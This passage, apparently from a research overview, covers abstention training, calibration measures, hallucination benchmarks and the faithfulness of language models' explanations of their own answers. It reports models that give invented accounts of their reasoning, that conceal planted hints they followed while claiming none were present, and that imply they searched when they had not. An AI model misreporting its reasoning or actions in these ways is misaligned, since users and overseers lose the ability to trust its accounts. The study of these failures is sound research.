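*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives a mathematical account of such collapses. Suppose a model answers with probability σ(v), where v is an internal score that training adjusts and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Each adjustment to v is proportional to the slope of the curve at v. At v = 0 the model answers half the time and the slope is 0.25. At v = −5 it answers 0.7% of the time and the slope is about 0.007, so the same evidence for answering has less than a thirtieth of its former effect. If the untrained model answers nearly everything and loses points on average, training pushes v down, and raising v again is then very difficult. Developers usually add a term that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour, but that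 pull shrinks with the slope too.

A common way of computing rewards can make this worse. Many developers use GRPO, in which the model produces a group of replies to each question and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. *KARL* (2026) found that, early in training, most of the groups that teach a model to abstain contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always scores highest in such a group, so the model can learn to abstain before it has found correct answers, which the paper calls an "abstention trap". Once every reply in a group is an abstention, all the replies score the same and the model can't learn from comparing them.

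One fix is to reward a model more for abstaining on harder questions. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which deals with models that search for information, estimates the model's chance p of answering each training question correctly, then sets the base reward for abstaining at 1 − p. When p is 0.7, the reward for abstaining is 0.3 and the expected reward for answering is 0.7. When p is 0.2, the reward for abstaining rises to 0.8. If the model abstains too often across a batch of questions, the method reduces that reward.

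Models trained to decline questions that have no answer still make mistakes. *TIAR* (2026) trained models with 8 billion parameters to do this. Across its tests, they declined about 46% to 100% of the questions they should have declined, and about 73% to 99% of the questions they declined were ones they should have declined.

How often a model should decline to answer depends on what it is used for. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), changing the reward for "I don't know" changed how much accuracy models gave up to hallucinate less. A fixed penalty for wrong answers fixes this trade-off during training. The penalty of 1 used in a method called TruthRL corresponds to answering whenever confidence is above 50%, which may be suitable for trivia questions but hardly for questions about drug doses. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right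 for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains a single model to follow whatever confidence target it is given, and reports that this largely preserves the model's general abilities. A user could then ask the same model for its best guess or for an answer only when it is nearly certain, provided that its confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

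## How confidence is measured, and how far it matches accuracy

In research on language models, "confidence" can mean the probability a model assigns to its words, the figure it gives when asked how sure it is, or the certainty its wording conveys. An answer can be confident in one of these senses but not in another.

### Three measures of one answer

A model's answer can show different levels of confidence depending on how confidence is measured. Suppose a user asks when a small-town bridge opened, and a model replies, "The bridge opened in 1931." When it reached the year, the model gave "1931" a probability of 50% and divided the rest among other years. The wording suggests certainty because it contains no "probably" or "I think". When the user asks how sure it is, the model replies "90%".

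The token probability, the stated confidence figure and the wording can disagree because they arise in different ways. The probability is part of the computation that picks each token. The model generates the stated figure as text, just as it generates the year, and nothing in the design forces that figure to equal the probability the model gave the year. The wording follows the style of the training text and of the replies that raters preferred. Encyclopedias give dates without hedging, and a model that imitates them will do the same whether or not it has learned the date.

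Token probabilities reflect doubt about phrasing as well as facts. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are all good answers to the same question. If a model divides its probability evenly among them, each gets a third at most, even if all its answers name Paris. Confidence stated as a number avoids this problem, and a user can ask any chatbot for it, but models tend to repeat the same few numbers. Confidence expressed in words is the hardest to measure, because someone first has to decide how much doubt a word like "probably" expresses.

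### Calibration error and the Brier score

To measure calibration, researchers collect many answers and sort them into groups by confidence, such as all answers given at 80% to 90%. In each group they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that are right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

calibration error = Σ (n_k / N) × |a_k − c_k|

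Here N is the number of answers, n_k is the number in group k, a_k is the share of those answers that are right, and c_k is their average confidence. If a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers and 70 are right, the gap is 20 points.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, does not require grouping the answers. It is the average squared difference between the model's confidence in each answer, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. In the example, each of the 70 right answers adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the 30 wrong ones adds 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 25, which divided by 100 answers gives a score of 0.25. A model that stated 50% confidence every time would get the same score. If the model in the example had stated 70%, it would have scored 0.21.

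The table compares four ways of assigning confidence to 100 answers, 70 of which are right. The last column gives the AUROC, the 0.5-to-1 scale used earlier. It is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all 100 | 20 points | 0.25 | 0.5 |
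| 70% for all 100 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 90% for 50 answers (35 right), 50% for the other 50 (35 right) | 20 points | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% for 60 answers (54 right), 40% for the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

The model in the second row is perfectly calibrated but of little help to a user, because it gives every answer the same confidence. In the third row, average confidence equals overall accuracy only because overconfidence in one half of the answers offsets underconfidence in the other. The calibration error still includes both gaps because it averages their sizes and ignores their direction. The model in the last row has the same accuracy as the others, but its confidence figures help a user decide which answers to check.

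The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is p and the model states c, the expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The first term on the right does not depend on the stated confidence, and the second is zero only when c = p. With p = 0.7 and c = 0.9, the terms are 0.21 and 0.04, which add up to the 0.25 in the first row.

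### Semantic entropy

One can also estimate a model's confidence without asking for it, by repeating the question and seeing whether the answers agree. This is the idea behind semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over a set of possibilities, and the possibilities here are meanings, not wordings. The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times at temperature 1, changing only the random seed.
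2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model, GPT-3.5 in the main experiments, makes this judgement.
3. Find the probability P(g) of each group g by adding up the probabilities of its answers, and compute −Σ P(g) × ln P(g).

If a model does not reveal its probabilities, one can calculate entropy from the share of samples in each group instead. Suppose that, of ten answers about the bridge, five give 1931, three give 1928 and two give 1935. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If all ten agree, it is 0, and if all ten differ, it is ln 10, or about 2.30. These values rank answers by how doubtful they are, but they are not percentages. A developer who wants a system to decline doubtful questions has to choose a cut-off.

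Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They used 400 test questions from each of five sets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school arithmetic. They withheld the background passages that come with some of the sets, because the models made too few errors when given them. For each question they took one low-temperature answer as the model's best attempt, sampled ten more answers, and checked whether high entropy predicted that the best attempt was wrong.

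Over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy, computed over exact wordings, averaged 0.691. The hidden-state classifier and the "True" probability, both described earlier, did about as well as ordinary entropy. The average for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. Semantic entropy also needs no labelled examples.

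Longer texts are harder, because two biographies of the same person may differ only because they cover different events. The team had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but no extensive online biographies. They split the texts into 150 factual claims and labelled each by hand as true or false. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the team computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This entropy identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

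The grouping step can go wrong. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these answers in separate groups and flagged a confabulation, although they were compatible and correct.

The method's inability to detect stable errors is a more serious problem, and it follows from the formula. Ten samples that all repeat the same myth have an entropy of 0, the same as ten correct answers. Training that made a model's answers more repeatable but no more accurate would lower the entropy and leave the errors in place. Farquhar and colleagues counted errors of every kind in their tests, so they regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects arbitrary ones. They infer that arbitrary errors were a large share of the total. That inference concerns models from 2023 answering without the background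 passages, and the share may be different in current models.

### Calibration before and after post-training

An influential early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Kadavath's team also introduced the "True" probability that Farquhar's team used for comparison, and trained a model to predict whether it could answer a question. Farquhar and colleagues think their own results show that models are even better at this than Kadavath's team argued, because the sampled answers contain information about errors that the model does not report.

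OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) compared calibration before and after post-training. On multiple-choice exam questions, the pre-trained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after post-training. This fits the previous section's account that pre-training favours calibration and post-training can weaken it. The comparison used the probabilities of answer options, so it does not show how accurate GPT-4's stated percentages were.

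Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, are also trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks the model's final answer, for example to a mathematics problem, and rewards the model if it is correct. *RL-ARC* (2026) gives the standard reward as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a careful solution, and a confident error gets the same as a hesitant one. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), citing three studies from 2024 and 2025, reports that models trained this way are systematically overconfident. It also points out that some systems use stated confidence to decide which answers need checking, so confident errors go unchecked.

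One remedy is to include the Brier score in the reward, as RL-ARC does. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 or 0 for the answer, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. At a stated confidence of 90%, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. At 50%, it is 0.75 or −0.25. If the true chance of being right is p, stating p maximizes the average reward at p², so greater accuracy still increases the reward.

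Trained models do not fully achieve this. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* found that even when training explicitly targeted calibration, the models' stated figures still clustered on a few values, which right and wrong answers shared. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the problem to the figures a model tends to give before reinforcement learning begins. If a model almost always writes "95%", it will rarely try "40%", and training cannot reinforce a reply that never appears. The paper's remedy is to first train the model on a wide range of confidence figures, derived from its own attempts at each problem. This improved both calibration across 16 benchmarks and how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

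*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* proposes a different fix, CREDO, in which the model expresses its confidence without sampling words. Training can then adjust the confidence estimate directly, rather than indirectly by rewarding or penalising whole replies. In tests on mathematics and computer code, CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods compared.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) looked at what calibration training changes inside a model. After training, most of the model's remaining errors came with low stated confidence, and its reasoning was no less accurate. The training mainly changed the late layers, which suggests that the model already had a signal of doubt and learned to express it more selectively. This agrees with the evidence from refusal features and hidden states described earlier.

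Together these studies suggest that reasoning models are overconfident partly because of how training rewards them, and that developers can reduce this overconfidence. The evidence comes largely from academic benchmarks with answers that a program can check, so it doesn't show that the percentage a commercial chatbot states about a medical or legal question has become trustworthy.

### Error and abstention rates in 2026

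Some benchmarks measure whether a model abstains when it should, instead of asking it for a percentage. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), one of the most widely reported, has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A program writes the questions from authoritative sources and filters out those that are ambiguous or too easy. The tested model has no search tool and is told to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. Another language model grades the replies as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

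The main score, which runs from −100 to 100, is

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

An error costs as much as a correct answer earns, so by the formula in the previous section a model gains by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. Jackson and colleagues also report accuracy, which is the share of all questions answered correctly, and what they call the hallucination rate:

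hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

This rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it does not answer correctly. When the benchmark came out, only three of 36 models had an index above zero, and Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest, at 4.8.

The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The first two rows use the original questions. The last two use Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that dropped questions most models had come to answer correctly. Scores are therefore not comparable across versions. Some entries are calculated from the published figures, and rounding affects the totals.

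| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partly correct or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (original questions) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| GPT-5.5 (original questions) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (v1.1) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Accuracy and the hallucination rate both rose between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This is possible because the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly, and that second number fell. Out of every 100 questions in a deliberately hard set, GPT-5 failed to answer 61 correctly, and 49 of its replies were wrong. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 43 and 37. Wrong answers became less common, but the other failures, mostly admissions of ignorance and partly correct answers, fell by half. The newer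 model answered more questions correctly but was less likely to decline when it lacked the answer. As the newsletter writer karozieminski pointed out, GPT-5.5's hallucination rate of 86% does not mean that it is wrong 86% of the time.

Anthropic's Mythos models show a similar trade-off. In Anthropic's tests without search, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Mythos 5.1's net score was slightly lower.

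Which model scores higher therefore depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 68 to 59. With the benchmark's penalty of 1 point, Carbon leads by 54 to 46. With a penalty of 3 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 75%, the same answers would give Carbon about 45 and Fable about 2. A user who can easily check each answer might still prefer Fable.

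A low hallucination rate alone is weak evidence of knowledge. In a September 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A program that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, and its index of 0 would have placed it fourth among the 36 models at launch. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the v1.1 questions, at 4%, but its index is not among the top three, so its accuracy cannot be above about 49%.

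Top scores have risen quickly. On the original questions, the best index rose from 4.8 to 13 when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes this gain mainly to greater accuracy. The best index had reached 33 by April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, and 44 by September, when GPT-6 Astra led. Part of the early gain may come from how the questions were chosen. Jackson and colleagues used 2025 models' results to ensure the set was difficult, which could have lowered those models' scores more than their successors'.

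A second benchmark penalises errors more gently. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cleaned up an OpenAI test called SimpleQA by removing duplicates, correcting wrong reference answers and balancing the topics, which left 1,000 questions. The main score, F1, combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones:

F1 = 2 × correct / (all questions + attempted questions)

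An extra guess raises F1 if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. The best model in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6 out of 100, so it could have raised its score by guessing whenever it was more than about 28% confident. A guess has to be more likely to be wrong for abstaining to help under F1 than in AA-Omniscience, so a model tuned for one measure may look too cautious or too bold on the other.

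OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test based on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI measured how often a new reply contained any error and how often it repeated the reported one. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures, especially when it had little time to reason. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so error rates on them are much higher than in everyday use. The test does not measure whether Astra's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

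Outside researchers have questioned how much can be learned from such results. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. Each score in OpenAI's launch post is the highest at any level of reasoning effort, which may be better than what a user gets at an ordinary setting.

### Long answers, search and false premises

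AA-Omniscience, SimpleQA Verified and the closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests, all test short factual answers that a model has to recall. The FACTS part includes only questions that models found difficult, on topics that many users look up. Wikipedia must support every answer, so a model has probably seen the fact in training. These choices make grading reliable, but most people ask chatbots for explanations, summaries or advice, often with a search tool switched on.

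A long answer contains many claims, and its error rate depends on how the claims are counted. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives figures for 2024 and 2025 models on real ChatGPT requests with web access.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
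| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

For the thinking version of GPT-5, 4.5% of claims were false, or about one false claim for every three responses, yet fewer than one response in 20 contained a major error. These figures describe the same replies but would give a reader quite different impressions of the model. The error rates are also far below the 49% of answers that GPT-5 got wrong on AA-Omniscience, because ordinary requests are easier than expert questions and the model could look things up. Since both conditions differed, the comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from search.

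Models with search tools can answer as if they had searched when they had not, a failure that closed-book tests cannot detect. For the Astra card, OpenAI tested this by giving models tasks that normally need a search while the search tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool in its final message ten times as often as Astra.

Most benchmark questions also have a correct answer, unlike the question about Coward's "dynamic canonicity", which rested on something the user had made up. Anthropic separately tests whether models reject false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model did so 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. On a multilingual test of factual knowledge, Mythos Preview was wrong on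 12.1% of questions and unsure on 55.2%. The summary calls this well calibrated, but establishing that would also require knowing how often the model would have been right on the questions it declined.

The wording of a reply also has little effect on its grade in AA-Omniscience. A reply counts as "not attempted" only if it gives no answer. If a bridge opened in 1928, "It may have been 1931, but I'm not sure" is therefore graded as incorrect, the same as "The bridge opened in 1931", although a user who read the hedged reply would be more likely to look up the date.

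## Explanations a model invents for its own answers

A user can ask a model how it reached its answer. The explanation tends to be as fluent as the answer, and it can be a confabulation even when the answer is right. An explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced the answer. Psychologists have found that people often give unfaithful explanations too, and the experiments that showed this suggest how to test a model.

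### Reasons people give for what they do

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

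Nisbett and Wilson also describe an older experiment by Norman Maier on whether people can tell where an idea came from. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving as he walked past, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they had thought of it, they gave answers such as "It just dawned on me." One participant, a psychology professor, described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord.

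Some participants had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found did not help. All of them credited the twirled weight and denied that the moving cord had helped.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that when people are asked to explain a response, they often judge what would plausibly cause it instead of consulting a memory of what went on in their minds. They base this judgment on theories they share with others in their culture. Their explanation is correct whenever the real cause is also a plausible one.

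To test this, Nisbett and Bellows gave participants a job applicant's file and varied five facts, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee during her interview. The participants rated her on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the file guessed how facts like these would influence such ratings. The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

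| Rating | Participants' reports and the real effects | Participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants were accurate only about intelligence, where everyone has similar ideas about what ought to count. The observers were just as accurate there, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson therefore argue that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider who has only a general description of the situation.

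These studies have limits, many of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. The researchers chose situations they expected to mislead people, and some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. The studies also do not rule out that people could sometimes observe their own thinking, for example with coaching. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article "mixed", because it was very widely cited but no experimental programme had continued its work.

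Split-brain patients are a more extreme case, because the experimenter knows that the speaker lacks the relevant information. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat epilepsy. In an experiment by Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux, a patient's left hemisphere, which controls speech and the right hand, saw a chicken's claw. His right hemisphere, which controls the left hand, saw a snow scene. His right hand pointed to a picture of a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When the experimenter asked why, he answered that the claw went with the chicken "and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed" (quoted in Marinsek, Turner and colleagues, 2014, *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*). In another experiment, researchers instructed a patient's right hemisphere to stand up. He stood, then explained that he was thirsty and wanted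 a drink.

In *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), Gazzaniga attributes such stories to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere that looks for reasons even where there are none. Later research complicates the idea that the two hemispheres are isolated. According to *Visual integration across fixation*, split-brain patients can detect and locate objects anywhere in their visual field and report them in speech. This finding weakens some conclusions about divided consciousness, but the story about the chicken shed is still false.

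In each of these cases, a process the speaker could not observe produced the behaviour, and when asked for a reason, the speaker gave one that fitted the visible facts. A language model is in a similar position. Most of its computation never appears in the text it writes, its post-training favours answering questions, and its training text is full of people explaining themselves.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

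Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers and found two parallel routes. For 36 + 59, one route approximates the problem as a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and arrives at a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits. It has something like a memorised addition-table entry for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which gives a number ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

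Neither route carries a 1, but when the team asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. The team also traced how Haiku reached 95 in this longer conversation and found the same two routes.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to add as training adjusted its parameters to make its predictions more accurate, whatever method resulted. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, whose writers had mostly learned to carry digits. A person who knew nothing about Haiku would have predicted the same explanation, so by Nisbett and Wilson's standard the reply is not evidence that Haiku was aware of how it added.

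Haiku also uses the last-digit route when nobody has asked for a sum. The researchers saw this when it predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. A volume's year is its number plus 1959, so the model was again adding 36 and 59. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" feature with one for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A model can therefore give the right year for an article without remembering the article.

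### Tests with planted hints

Circuit tracing is slow and often fails, so most researchers test explanations without looking inside the model. They usually study chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. An early and influential test was *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin and three colleagues. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts how Turpin's team added text to the prompt that favoured a particular answer. The models' answers shifted significantly towards the favoured one, but their written reasoning did not mention the added text.

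*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models trained to reason at length mention the hints they use. A model answers the same question with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model chooses C only when the hint is there, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint in 39% of such cases. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* also describes reasoning models that wrote that they saw no hints in a question while demonstrably using one.

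A replication, *Lie to Me* (2026), found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints it followed at a much higher rate, 74.8%. A gap that wide for one model suggests the rate depends heavily on the choice of hints and questions, and on what the grader accepts as a mention. Even at the higher rate, the model's reasoning did not acknowledge the hint in about a quarter of the answers that followed one. DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025, so neither figure describes today's strongest models.

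*Lie to Me* also cites a study that found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. That study used only one kind of hint, a suggestion from the user. Other research it cites indicates that the reasoning a model writes before its reply may be more faithful than the reply itself, so people who see only the reply may get a less faithful explanation.

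*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks, without artificial planted hints. One sign is inconsistency. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and "yes" again in a fresh conversation when asked whether B is longer than A. If it gives different arguments for the two answers, at least one of them probably justifies an answer the model reached some other way. Models trained to reason did better than others on these tests but still sometimes failed.

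These tests compare outputs, so they can show that an explanation leaves something out, but not what happened inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues traced Haiku's internal computation in one such case. They asked it for a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and said that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku cannot calculate that cosine directly. The tracing showed that it worked backwards from 4. The cosine had to be 4/5, or 0.8, to give that result, so Haiku wrote a value beginning with 0.8 and presented it as a step towards the answer. When the team suggested a different answer, Haiku changed its reasoning to reach that one.

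For comparison, they gave Haiku a problem that required the square root of 0.64, again with a suggested answer. Its written reasoning looked much like its reasoning on the earlier problem, but this time Haiku actually computed the square root of 64 and reached the correct result whatever the user suggested.

### When a model needs its written steps

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to check option C first, but the check it writes out might be what settles the answer. The explanation would then leave out one cause and report another correctly.

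A related argument is that written reasoning is more reliable when the model could not do the task without it. A model performs only a limited amount of computation for each token. It may be able to add 36 and 59 within that limit, but to multiply two six-digit numbers it would generally have to write partial results and use them in later steps. A reader can then see results that the model uses. Following a hint takes little computation, so a model can do it without mentioning the hint. On this view, hint tests examine the conditions in which written reasoning is least informative. The research organisation METR took a similar position in the title of a 2025 post, *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*.

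Researchers can check whether a model needs its written steps by interfering with them. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, and then checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same when half the reasoning is removed, the model did not need that half. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises the study as showing that models could still reach the correct answer after such changes. Faithfulness therefore has to be tested task by task.

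The cosine example also shows a limit of the argument from necessity. Haiku's final answer did depend on its written value of 0.8, which it then multiplied by 5, but the model had chosen that value to fit the user's suggestion. Interfering with written steps can show that an answer depends on them, but not where the steps came from.

### Experiments on introspection

Models can sometimes report correctly on their own workings. To test this, researchers change a model's internal state so that they know what a correct report would be. In concept injection, they take a pattern of internal activity that represents a concept, add it to the model's activity during another task, and ask the model about its own state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude models could sometimes detect an injection, and concludes that current models have "at least a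 limited, functional form of introspective awareness". Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the newest and most capable models in the study, did best. The paper cautions that injection puts a model in an unnatural situation, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) lists four criteria that the experiment was meant to establish:

- Accuracy: the report is correct.
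- Grounding: the report depends on the state it describes, and would change if that state changed.
- Internality: the model does not simply infer its state by reading its own earlier output.
- Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in that state before it puts this into words.

Haiku's account of its addition fails the first criterion. The second separates a true self-report from a lucky guess. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", it first activates features for Texas, although a direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributes. If a user asked how Haiku got its answer, "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" would be largely accurate. But a model that had memorised the answer would probably give the same explanation. Researchers could test whether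 the explanation is a true self-report by weakening the Texas features and seeing whether it changed along with the answer.

Some researchers have asked whether concept injection meets these criteria. An injection might just make a model more likely to say "yes". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work by Godet in which a model still detected injections more often than chance on a task without a yes-or-no answer. It also cites Lederman and Mahowald, who reproduced the effect in open models and examined the possibility that the injection makes the prompt look unusual to the model, which would then be reacting to the text and not to its own state.

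How well a model does also depends on how researchers ask. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept while a model processed earlier text, removed it, and then asked whether an injection had taken place. When asked plainly, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. With more elaborate prompts, accuracy rose to as much as 84.0%. Brief additional training can also help: Rivera and Africa, cited in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, trained models to detect up to 95.5% of injections without false alarms and to name 71.2% of concepts absent from the training. These results suggest that models contain information about their own states that they do not report by default, but do not show that an ordinary user gets that information by asking.

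Some philosophers and AI researchers use a less demanding standard for introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) accept one minimal case, in which a model correctly inferred its own temperature setting. If it inferred this from how erratic its text was, an outside reader could have done the same, and the report would fail both the third criterion and Nisbett and Wilson's test. Comșa and Shanahan reject another case, in which a model described the process behind its own "creative" writing.

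### What a model's account is worth as evidence of origin

Disputes over credit resemble the creative-writing case. A model may propose a method and state that it worked the method out itself, or that it did not know of a researcher's earlier paper describing it. Either statement is weak evidence of where the method came from.

In the hint tests, the source was in the prompt, where a model could refer to it directly. Suppose that a planted source caused 100 of 200 answers, and that the model acknowledged it in 39% of those, DeepSeek-R1's lower rate, and never acknowledged it in the other 100. Of the 161 answers without an acknowledgement, 61 (38%) would still have come from the source. At the higher rate of 74.8%, the share would be 20%. Ideas from training data are likely to be harder to acknowledge, because the model has no record of their sources.

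A denial can be even less informative. In *Latent Introspection*, the model was almost equally likely to answer "no" to the plain question whether or not an injection had taken place. When a model says it does not know a paper, it may be relying on the rough signal described earlier, whether a name or title is familiar. It could still have learned the idea from a lecture, a forum post or a later article that never named the paper.

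A written derivation is better evidence than a bare claim that a model worked out a result itself, but it is not proof. A model that has memorised the result can write plausible steps towards it, as Haiku did with the user's suggested answer. Outsiders can therefore learn less from a company's statement about how its model made a discovery if the statement relies on the model's own account.

A model's admission that it borrowed an idea also needs checking. If a user asks which paper an idea came from, a model may name one because it is famous and on the right subject. Maier's participants also readily named a source for their idea, wrongly crediting the twirled weight.

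## Why fluent answers hide shallow understanding

A model's account of its own reasoning is unreliable, so readers usually have to judge an answer from the text alone. This is harder than it seems because people tend to take fluent writing as a sign of truth and understanding, and language models write fluently whether or not they can use the ideas they describe.

### Why easy reading feels like understanding

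Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily people take in information. Statements that are easier to take in seem truer, even when the ease has nothing to do with their content. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easier or harder to see against the background. People judged the clearly visible statements true more often than chance, and the less visible ones about as often as chance.

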